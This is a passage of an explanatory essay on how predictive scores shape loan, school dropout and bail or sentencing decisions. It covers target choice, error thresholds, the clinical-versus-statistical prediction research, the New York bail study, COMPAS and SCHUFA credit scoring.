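# Predictive analytics in loans, education and sentencing, and when a human must decide

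## How a prediction becomes a decision about a person

Predictive analytics uses data on past cases to estimate how likely a future outcome is for a particular person, such as a borrower defaulting, a pupil dropping out or police arresting an offender again. Lenders, schools and courts use these estimates in pivotal decisions, meaning those that strongly shape a person's life chances, such as decisions about loans, school places and sentences. In some places an official considers the estimate along with other information, while in others the estimate alone determines the outcome and nobody reviews the case.

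The practice dates from the 1920s, when the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess drew up parole tables for Illinois. For each number of favourable facts in a prisoner's record, the tables gave the rate at which earlier prisoners with the same number had succeeded on parole. Consumer lenders took up credit scoring from the 1950s. Both methods, and the regression models that followed, used facts that somebody had picked in advance. Machine learning instead searches data for whatever patterns best fit the outcome, and it often predicts better but is harder to understand (Rona-Tas, 2020, *Predicting the Future*). Schools started using prediction later, but it spread quickly. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of respondents to a US Department of Education survey had some version of an early warning system for dropout (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from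 Wisconsin Public Schools*).

A woman applies to a bank for a loan of 5,700 dollars. A thirteen-year-old at a state school in Wisconsin has started to miss classes. A man convicted of burglary waits for a judge to sentence him. In each case, somebody wants to know what the person will do next, and a computer can produce a numerical prediction.

### From a target to an action

Before a system can predict anything, someone has to choose its target, the recorded outcome that it will predict. For the loan the obvious target is default, which the lender has to define. Rona-Tas notes that the lender must decide, among other things, whether default means 90 days without payment or 180, how to treat a partial payment, and what to do when the lender itself caused the delay. Default is also not quite what the bank cares about, since customers who pay late also pay penalties and can be very profitable.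 Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's education department launched in 2012, predicts whether a pupil will graduate from high school on time, so a pupil who needs a fifth year counts the same as one who leaves for good. For the convicted man the usual target is rearrest, because courts have records of arrests but not of undetected crimes. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that people whom the police are more likely to arrest for the same conduct will therefore look more criminal in the data.

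A case from American health care shows how much the choice of target matters. A health system wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and its software predicted their future medical costs. Black patients who were just as ill had cost less in the past, so the software ranked them lower. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) treats the resulting racial disparity as avoidable by picking a better target. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, are less sure, because the health system's real aim may have been to cut costs. In that case, the problem was the aim itself, since the target suited it.

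The next step is to collect past cases, but lenders and courts have incomplete records. A bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, and a court can observe whether someone offends while free only if that person was not in custody. An analyst can extrapolate from the people who got loans to those who did not, or assume that everyone refused would have defaulted. Mitchell and colleagues call assumptions of the second kind convenient and unlikely to hold. Schools have less of this problem because they can observe whether a pupil graduates on time regardless of the prediction.

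An analyst then fits a model by finding the mathematical function that best connects the facts known about each past person to what happened afterwards. In credit scoring, those facts include amounts owed, late payments and earlier defaults. The Wisconsin system uses over 40, including test scores, family income, race and school size. The model produces a score, which is an estimate of the probability that someone with these recorded facts will have the outcome. Two reasonable models that use different facts can rank the same two pupils in opposite orders.

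The computer then scores a new applicant mechanically, by putting her facts into the function and returning, say, 20%. The model captures how the more distant past predicted the recent past. Using it on her assumes, in Rona-Tas's account, that the present will predict the future in the same way.

The last steps are to set a threshold, the score at which the decision changes, and to act. Wisconsin divides its continuous score into risk categories, and school counsellors use these to decide which incoming pupils to look at first. Someone also chooses which actions are available, and even a very good score is not much use if all of them are bad. Mitchell and colleagues note that researchers usually reduce a pretrial hearing to "release" or "detain" and a loan application to "grant" or "deny", although a court could also send text-message reminders of hearing dates or pay for transport, and a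 bank could offer a longer loan at a lower rate.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose that the bank, as an experiment, lends to 1,000 applicants regardless of their scores and waits to see what happens. The model had given 200 of them a 20% risk of default and the other 800 a 2% risk. The bank's proposed rule is to refuse the 200. These invented counts compare the rule with what the borrowers did:

| Score and proposed decision | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
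|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk: refuse | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| 2% risk: approve | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a prediction of an outcome that does not occur. Here the predicted outcome is default, so the false positives are the 160 people whom the rule would refuse and who in fact repaid. A false negative is a failure to predict an outcome that does occur: the 16 who defaulted after the rule had waved them through. (The labels flip if one thinks of repayment as the thing predicted, and Rona-Tas uses them that way round, so it pays to check before comparing figures from different authors.)

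The rule would refuse 160 people who repaid. They are 17% of everyone who repaid, which makes the rule look tolerable, but 80% of everyone it would refuse, which makes it look terrible. Both figures are correct. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that grouping people by what they went on to do is closer to the point of view of the people being judged. Grouping them by the decision is closer to the view of the institution, which knows only the score when it decides.

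The scores in the table are calibrated, meaning that the predicted risks match how often people default. Of the 200 applicants given a 20% risk, 40 (20%) defaulted, and of the 800 given a 2% risk, 16 (2%) did. A model that gave all 1,000 applicants a risk of 5.6% would also be calibrated, because 56 of them defaulted, but it wouldn't help distinguish one applicant from another. Calibration still matters because threshold calculations depend on it.

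### Where the threshold comes from

Let *p* be the probability that the applicant defaults, *G* what the bank gains if she repays and *L* what it loses if she does not. Refusing her leaves the bank where it was. Lending to her gives it, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

and the bank does better to refuse when this is negative. That happens when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which rearranges to

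*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the bank earns 300 on a repaid loan and loses 5,700 on a default, the cut-off is a default risk of 300 / 6,000, or 5%. One default wipes out the profit from nineteen good loans, so the bank refuses people who will very probably repay. Elkan (2001) derives the general formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The cut-off is the extra cost of a false positive over a correct decision, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of a false negative. His example is a large credit card payment, which a bank can sensibly decline even though it is most likely legitimate.

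Applied to the table, the rule earns the bank 144,000, while lending to everyone would have lost it 36,000. Yet lending to everyone is more "accurate", since it treats 944 of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with 824 under the rule. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors cost the bank more than others. This is easy to overlook because common software sets a threshold even if nobody has thought about one. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the default is a probability of 50%, at which the bank would have refused nobody. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page of the library's documentation, says this default is most likely not the best choice for the task.

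The figures for *G* and *L* also need care. A well-known set of German credit data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so refusing a good customer must cost the same as refusing a bad one. The mistake does not change the cut-off here, which is one in six either way, but it makes the bank's totals wrong.

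The bank can work out the threshold that best serves its own interests almost entirely from its accounts, but the formula leaves out the applicant's interests. Suppose one thinks that wrongly refusing a creditworthy person does her harm worth 1,600, and that this harm should count. The cost of a false positive rises from 300 to 1,900, and the cut-off moves from 5% to 1,900 / 7,600, which is 25%. All 200 people with a score of 20% now get their loans, although neither the model nor the data has changed. The bank is 180,000 worse off, so left to itself it has every reason not to count this harm. Counting the applicant's interests could also lower the cut-off, since a default can damage the borrower's credit record. According to *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022), a decision-maker who wants to be fair to the people affected generally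 has to depart from the rule that best serves its own goal, and deciding what their interests are worth requires further value judgements.

For the convicted man, no accounts show how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a judge must choose between prison and a community sentence, and cares only about preventing another offence (real sentencing has other purposes). If needless imprisonment is exactly as bad as a further offence, the judge should imprison when the risk is above 50%. If needless imprisonment is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. If the offence is ten times as bad, it is about 9%. People disagree about that ratio for reasons unrelated to statistics, so more data would not bring them closer to agreement. For the pupil, a false positive may waste only an hour of a counsellor's time, while a false negative may leave the pupil without a diploma, which argues for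 a low cut-off. But the budget often determines the cut-off. A mentoring scheme with thirty places takes the thirty pupils with the highest scores, so the cut-off is the thirtieth pupil's score.

The threshold rule also rests on assumptions that can fail. One is that the score is close to the true probability. Elkan describes a common type of model that tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too extreme, and he recommends finding the threshold for such a model by trial on real cases. Another assumption is that an error does the same harm to everyone. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this, since being refused a loan for a degree is hardly the same loss as being refused a loan of the same size for a holiday home. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that a decision rule that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another, even though the predictions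 are identical. When people cannot agree on a single ratio of harms but can agree on a range, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends judging a model only over the thresholds in that range.

### Who applies the rule, and where it came from

Institutions can connect a score to a decision in more than one way. In a solely automated decision, no person is meaningfully involved. The applicant fills in a form, the computer compares her score with the threshold, and she gets her answer. Rona-Tas thinks banks use algorithms in consumer lending because an algorithm can make rough guesses cheaply, quickly and on a large scale.

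A score-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing a score. Judges make such decisions when the case papers include a risk score, and so do school administrators in Wisconsin when they log in to see the predictions the state publishes online. The state recommends, but does not require, that schools attend to the high-risk group first. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) reports that the state's lists and the schools' own lists of struggling pupils do not always match, and that what administrators do with a list depends on local willingness and capacity. Score-assisted arrangements can therefore range from close reliance on the score to complete neglect of it. The state still influences the outcome by drawing the line between "high" and "low" risk, since a busy counsellor sees that label first.

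The remaining option is to leave the decision to a person or a committee, with no score. Rona-Tas observes that banks use algorithms for modest consumer loans but have a committee decide on a multimillion-dollar corporate loan, and that universities appoint professors by discussion, without a points formula. He takes this as a sign that institutions trust human judgement more when more is at stake. It could equally reflect the applicant's bargaining power, since he also says that a large corporate borrower has leverage over the bank that a consumer lacks.

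The word "algorithm" tends to blur the difference between who applies a rule and how the rule came about. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe software that predicts nothing and merely carries out rules officials have already written, such as the conditions for a welfare benefit. This software can still go badly wrong, because it can only take account of facts its designers foresaw. In one American system for assessing people's need for a carer, the form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

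Other software learns to copy past human decisions. An essay-marking program, for instance, learns from the grades teachers gave to earlier essays. It may match their grades quite well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the argument is coherent.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use college admissions to show how a rule learned by predicting a target differs from one that people write themselves. Under the traditional approach, staff debate how much weight to give achievement, character and hardship. Under the predictive approach, they debate the target instead, agree on one, perhaps the grades an applicant would earn at college, and derive the weights from data. The advantage is that choosing a target makes the rule's purpose explicit, while a written rule can conceal it. The chapter cites research on American housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households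 with crushing rents and rarely explained why. The drawback is that every other consideration, such as need or what a student would bring to the college, has to fit inside that one target or be left out.

Most working systems mix written and learned rules. In Wisconsin, the data determined how much weight to give each of the 40-odd facts about a pupil, but officials chose on-time graduation as the target. A threshold applied to a learned model's output is also a written rule, and officials can change it without changing the model.

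## How well outcomes can be predicted, and how people compare

An experienced teacher, loan officer or judge can also predict what a person will do, without any model. Researchers have compared such predictions with those of formulas for almost a century, and the experts have seldom been more accurate. But a formula can be more accurate than an expert and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, so it also matters how well anyone can predict these outcomes.

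### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its modern form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called it clinical prediction when a trained person reads a file, perhaps meets the subject, and forms a view, and statistical prediction when a formula or table combines facts according to past rates and always gives the same answer for the same facts. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the question to outcomes from a short list, such as succeeding or failing on parole, and thought expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

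Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the formula did at least as well in all of them. (Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

The oldest study tested Burgess's parole tables, a simple tally of 21 facts worth one point each, against prison psychiatrists. By Recht's figures, 86% of the men the tables rated likely to succeed did succeed, and 51% of those rated likely to fail did fail. One psychiatrist was right about 85% of predicted successes and 30% of predicted failures, and the other about 80% and 51%. Both psychiatrists classed some men as "uncertain", while the tables gave a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl, who count three psychiatrists,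 put them slightly ahead of the tables on successes and well behind on failures.

A 1943 study is closer to what schools do now. It compared counsellors' predictions of new college students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, notes from an earlier interviewer, and an interview of their own. They did about as well as the equation for women and somewhat worse for men.

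Experts may still be needed to make the observations that a formula uses. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the formula's 30 inputs included some very loose psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The formula identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff, in conference, identified 52%. The staff's weakness seems to have been in combining the observations.

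The largest summary of this research, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The people making predictions included doctors, social workers, parole boards and admissions committees. The outcomes ran from medical diagnoses and success in training to parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. "Mechanical" methods ranged from a single test score with a cut-off to an early form of artificial intelligence. Grove and his colleagues excluded studies in which the human and mechanical predictions were about different people, and comparisons in which the clinicians could decline to judge hard cases.

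In their early account of the results, Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring one side if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. In the final paper, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht also reports a separate 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in the rest.

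Nearly half the studies in the larger analysis were ties, so these results are less lopsided than the literature's reputation suggests. Grove and Meehl would award the ties to the formula because it is cheaper, which is reasonable if only accuracy and cost matter. Their better argument is that the clinicians had no reliable lead despite their experience, training and extra information. In most of the studies, they had all the formula's information and more, and the reverse was never true. The eight studies in which the clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where experts should expect to outperform a formula.

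### Why the formula tends to win

Recht argues that the contest is close to rigged, because the way of keeping score decides the winner. Suppose a judge of the contest gives each prediction *p* a penalty *S*(*p*, *y*), where *y* is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and then averages the penalties. Take all the people who have the same recorded facts, and let *q* be the share of them who had the outcome. If they all receive the same prediction, their average penalty is

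*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

The only fact about these people that affects the average penalty is *q*, the rate for their group. A common penalty is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², which is the squared difference between the prediction *p* and the outcome *y*. Its average is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction for every member of the group is the group's rate, which an actuary would try to estimate from past cases.

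Suppose 30% of pupils with a certain record drop out. A formula that gives every pupil with that record a 30% risk has an average penalty of 0.21. A counsellor who predicts with certainty which three in ten will drop out and which won't has an average penalty of 0.42 if her picks are no better than chance, and zero if they are all correct.

The argument is no longer true by definition for that last possibility, because it assumes that people with the same recorded facts must get the same prediction. A counsellor who knows something that isn't in the record can reasonably predict different outcomes for them. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction that week than the table does. The mathematics shows that nobody can beat the right group rate using the recorded facts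 alone, but we need the studies to know that experts with additional facts usually fail to beat it too.

Meehl accepted that experts notice "broken legs", the unusual facts that make a case different, but he still held that "always the actuary will have the final word." He wanted somebody to count how often experts are right when they say that a case is different, and to ignore them if they still do worse than the statistical table.

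The psychologist Gordon Allport raised a deeper objection in 1942, denying that group rates apply to individuals at all. He wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar argument in medicine by pointing out that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's table. Hill's point seems right, since an expert who learns from experience is also generalising from past cases, usually from fewer of them and without writing them down. The expert may still know something relevant about the particular case, but calling a judgement individual gives no reason to think it accurate.

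Experts also use the facts they have less well than they believe. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, collects the evidence on judges. In one American study, judges said they weighed a long list of considerations when setting bail, but they appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. In an experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best described what three-quarters of the participants did, and a later study found much the same in two British courts. Asylum judges differ enormously in how often they grant asylum, even where courts assign cases at random. These findings suggest that two people with the same file may get different decisions depending on who reads it. They don't measure how well judges predict, and a two-factor rule can be quite accurate.

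### Bail in New York, and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail decisions are harder to check than counsellors' forecasts of grades because court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes the data contain.

The simplest approach is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, but this can make an algorithm look better than it is. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this assumption when they simulated the effects of a sentencing tool in Virginia. A judge sees things that the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If she jails people partly for those reasons, and the reasons are good ones, the people in jail are more dangerous than their records suggest. An algorithm that would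 release them would then do worse than the simulation predicts.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round the problem in a 2018 study of roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York suited the study because judges there were supposed to base release decisions on risk, chiefly the risk that a defendant would not return to court, and not on the punishment he deserved. The researchers fitted a model to the records of released defendants, using facts such as their current charge and criminal history. The model used gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers then applied it to defendants whose records had not been used to fit it.

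The way round selective labels depends on two features of the courts. Judges differ in leniency, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Chance decided who went before whom, so the two sets of 100 should be alike on average, even in ways that no file records. The comparison then runs as follows:

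1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows how every one of them behaved.
2. Let the algorithm "jail" the ten with the highest scores. It has now released 80, the same number as the strict judge.
3. Count how many of those 80 failed to appear, and compare that with the strict judge's 80.

If the algorithm's 80 did better, it chose its ten additional defendants better than the strict judge chose hers. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved.

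The method can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. To simulate a complete policy, Kleinberg and his colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released, and they repeated the exercise under different assumptions about what the judges had seen. In the published simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A city could also choose a mixture with less of each benefit. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear in court.

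Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, above a certain level of predicted risk, the judges in the study hardly lowered their release rate as the risk rose. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to be hard on low-risk people whose charge was serious. The additional people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk, not just from the most dangerous of those whom lenient judges would release. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges. Its estimates of risk were no better than theirs, so its advantage presumably came from applying their habits consistently.

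The judges may have predicted well but had other goals. A judge who is reluctant to jail people with jobs, for example, will knowingly release some risky defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether concern for employment or marriage could explain their results, and found that the gains remained. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a more general test, which the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains in a report on the same New York data. The test assumes that the judge predicts accurately from the file and whatever else she sees in court, then makes the decision that best fits her preferences. The researcher looks for decisions that such a judge could not have made.

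As a simplified example, suppose that 40% of the young defendants a judge releases fail to appear, and that the records of more lenient judges show that at most 25% of the older defendants she jails would have failed to appear. If she applied a consistent cut-off for risk, however strict, the people she releases would on average fall below it and the people she jails above it. The cut-off would therefore have to be both at least 40% and at most 25%, which is impossible. Private knowledge of individual defendants cannot justify her decisions, because it would only have helped her sort people correctly around the cut-off. The only remaining justification is that she values releasing young people for its own sake.

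Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges make systematic mistakes of this kind. The figure is a minimum because he counts a judge as mistaken only if no permitted set of preferences could explain her decisions. Most judges may still make no such mistakes. When he simulated giving an algorithm only the decisions where judges make systematic mistakes, the results were better than when judges decided every case. Replacing the judges in every case had mixed results, depending on how one weighs jailing against misconduct. These findings favour a more limited use of algorithms than the headline figures from the bail study would suggest.

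Other algorithms do worse. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, is a checklist of nine factors with rounded weights. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them, in a court where the choice was between release on a signature and a small or large cash bond. The tool made more errors overall than the judges, and it more often recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended again. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the team with improving on the rules of thumb that researchers had used for selective labels, so a weak method is not an obvious explanation for the result. A model fitted to one city's records is different from a national checklist, so the model's success is little evidence that the checklist works. The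 New York gains also come from a simulation that assumes the algorithm's choice takes effect, whereas judges in real courts can overrule it and often do.

### Strangers with a short description

In the same year as the New York study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment that seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They recruited people online who had no particular knowledge of criminal justice and showed them short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each defendant's age, sex, current charge and a few facts about past offences. The participants predicted whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years. Individually, they were right a little over 60% of the time, and the majority answer for each defendant was right about 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool already notorious for a dispute over its fairness to black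 defendants, was right about 65% of the time.

*Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms from human psychology, goes too far in saying that COMPAS "cannot" predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment behind that claim and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets.

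One reason was that Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, so people could learn during the experiment how often defendants reoffended and adjust their guesses. Judges may never learn what became of a defendant, and if they do, it is months later. When Lin and colleagues withheld the feedback, the human predictions became considerably worse. The algorithms also outperformed people when both received more information, which fits the older finding that people are better at collecting information than at combining it.

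Even without feedback, people in the experiments have an easier task than a judge in one respect, because every fact in the description is relevant and presented in the same neat form. A judge has to pick the relevant facts out of police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments, while looking at the defendant. But she may also learn something useful from all this, which an experiment with five lines of text cannot test. The judges in the New York study had whatever they learned in court, and they still did worse than the model.

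Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well as COMPAS, and this result still holds despite the reply. It suggests that most of what COMPAS can predict could be predicted from two facts on the first page of the defendant's file.

### How much there is to predict

Researchers usually use the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a risk tool ranks people. If one person who reoffended and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first a higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. In the reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and sentencing tools had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. The best of these tools therefore rank about one such pair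 in four incorrectly, and the worst do little better than chance.

Newer methods have not clearly improved prediction. Most tools in use still rely on traditional statistics, and simulations give conflicting results on whether machine learning predicts crime any better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this is because of the inputs. Machine learning excels at finding complicated patterns in images, sound and text, but a criminal risk tool uses only a few facts, such as age, criminal record and employment. Recht points out that large language models can now process detailed written records, so a computer can use facts that formerly only a person could read. This will improve predictions only if those records contain information about the future that the simple facts lack.

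In the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested whether far more information would improve predictions. The data included nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, most of them disadvantaged, whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly from a child's birth to the age of nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest, so they could not fit a model to the answers they were tested on.

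The 160 teams that completed the task chose their own methods, including the most advanced machine learning of the time. The organisers scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation between families that they accounted for. An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 means they were perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables, three about the mother and one measuring the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The teams also tended to mispredict the same families, whatever method they used.

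Four thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, and a survey can miss information that a bank or tax office would have. Predicting next year's missed loan payments from last year's is also easier than predicting a teenager's life six years ahead. Some things about people may therefore still be predictable, but the challenge is strong evidence against the idea that predictions of distant social outcomes are poor merely because nobody has yet applied a good enough method to detailed enough data.

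In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They concluded that many life outcomes are likely to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some of the things that shape a person's life happen after data collection ends, and the survey did not cover others. A human expert given the same file on the same date would also face both problems.

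### Better than a person, and usually wrong

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. If 1,000 people leave prison, 100 of them (10%) might go on to commit another violent offence. Suppose a test flags 70% of those who will reoffend and clears 70% of those who won't. It will correctly flag 70 of the 100 people who will reoffend, but also wrongly flag 270 of the 900 who won't. Of the 340 people labelled "high risk", 270 would not have committed another violent offence.

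The test has not changed its quality anywhere in that calculation. The false flags outnumber the true ones because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one. The same test does much better where the outcome is more common:

| Share of the 1,000 who reoffend | People flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 340 | 70 | 270 | 79% |
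| 30% | 420 | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 150 | 30% |

At a 10% rate, the test would have to clear 92% of the harmless people, while still catching 70 of the 100, for half its flags to be right. Nothing in the record of existing tools suggests that they come close to this.

People with a flag have a 21% risk and people without one have a risk of less than 5%, so the flags would be a good basis for deciding whom a probation officer should telephone first. However, the test accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people (measured by R²), much the same as the best entries for the four hardest outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge. A prediction that weak can still sort people into groups with very different average risks, but it can't be used to identify which of the 340 are the 70.

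Now suppose that a psychiatrist assesses the same 1,000 people and is right 60% of the time for both groups. She flags 60 people who will reoffend and 360 who won't. The test flags ten more people who will reoffend and 90 fewer who won't. If the state is going to detain everyone who is flagged, and is only choosing between the psychiatrist and the test, it should use the test.

That comparison doesn't justify detaining everyone with a flag. Doing so would mean holding almost four people who would have done no harm for each one who would have been violent, and whether that is acceptable depends on the ratio of harms discussed earlier. The comparison also doesn't show whether the recorded outcome was the right one to predict. The statistical rule's advantage won't last indefinitely either, because, as Recht warns, such rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and institutions may leave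 them in place for decades.

Recht adds that a person facing a decision cares more about how it affects him than about the average. The average still matters to him before anyone has looked at his case, since a more accurate method gives him a better chance of a correct decision. But once he is one of the 340, the test's overall record is little comfort. He needs someone to find out whether he is one of the 270, and the test can't do that because it has already used all the information it had.

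## Loans: predicting repayment

A young woman in Germany who has never missed a payment applies to a bank for an instalment loan. The bank asks for her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. This private company collects records from banks, shops and phone companies and tells them in return how likely a customer is to pay. It holds data on about 68 million people. Its file on her covers contracts, arrears, debt collection and addresses. BBVA, a bank that uses the scores, says in its guide *The new SCHUFA score* that the file leaves out income, savings, occupation and marital status.

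Since March 2026, SCHUFA has calculated its main score by adding up points for twelve criteria. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the most that each one can contribute:

| Criterion | Maximum points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | None on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
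| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short one |
| Mortgage | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Passed |
| Age of newest revolving credit | 36 | Two years, or no such credit |
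| Instalment loan history | 19 | A loan paid off |

The woman opened her first account when she moved to the city thirteen months ago. She has no debts, has applied for nothing since, and has passed an identity check. That gives her 681 points, plus whatever points she gets for her short history. SCHUFA calls 642 to 708 points "acceptable", 709 to 775 "good" and 776 or more "excellent", and it puts about 62% of the people it scores in the top class. People with an unpaid default on file, about 8% of the population, get no score.

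The bank adds what SCHUFA doesn't know, chiefly her income, and then approves the loan, refuses it or changes the price. Using the invented figures from earlier, a bank that loses *L* = 5,700 on a default breaks even if it earns

*G* = *p* × *L* / (1 − *p*)

on each loan that the borrower repays. That comes to 116 at a 2% risk of default, 300 at 5% and 1,425 at 20%. A bank that can vary its price may therefore lend to the 20% group at 1,425 each instead of refusing them, although the higher charge could itself push some of them into default. Of every 100 who accept, 80 will repay, having paid 1,125 more than the standard 300 because their records resembled those of the other 20. They are still false positives, but they pay a surcharge instead of receiving a refusal.

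Some customers never get a formal decision on credit. BBVA checks a customer's score when they open an account, then keeps using it to determine which credit products they are eligible for. Its staff review individual cases when a fraud alert stops an application.

### Why lending suits prediction

Lenders make millions of similar decisions and learn fairly soon how the loans turned out. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied American mortgage applicants using the credit records of 50 million people, and could observe defaults within 24 months of an application. By comparison, the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had data on about 4,000 families and had to predict outcomes six years later. A lender can also put a price on each kind of error, which a sentencing judge can't.

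A refused applicant can usually try another lender, so one bank's mistake need not decide whether she gets a loan. This protects her less if the other lenders buy the same score. SCHUFA's new score is due to replace six separate ones for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. An error in her file could already count against her at several firms, and with a single score, criteria that happen to disadvantage her can do the same.

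### The applicants nobody lent to

Lenders have the same selective labels problem as courts, since they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Testing a score only on approved applicants can mislead, because a bank that approves someone with a poor score probably has another reason to trust them.

Blattner and Nelson got round the problem in two ways. One was to check whether refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line, since more than 90% of mortgage applicants had some other credit product. Among people who got mortgages, these defaults were closely related to mortgage defaults. The method can't show how a refused applicant would have coped with mortgage payments, which are usually much larger.

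The other method resembles the comparison of lenient and strict judges. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend to all parts of their communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the same bank would have refused at another time. The bank's screening was telling good risks from bad ones if these borrowers default much more often than its average borrower, and was useless if they default at the same rate.

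A lender could also approve a random sample of applicants below its cut-off and track whether they repay. In the earlier example, each loan at a 20% risk loses 900 on average, so 100 experimental loans would cost the bank 90,000. The applicants who repaid would be better off, and the bank would learn whether its cut-off was in the right place.

### Thin files

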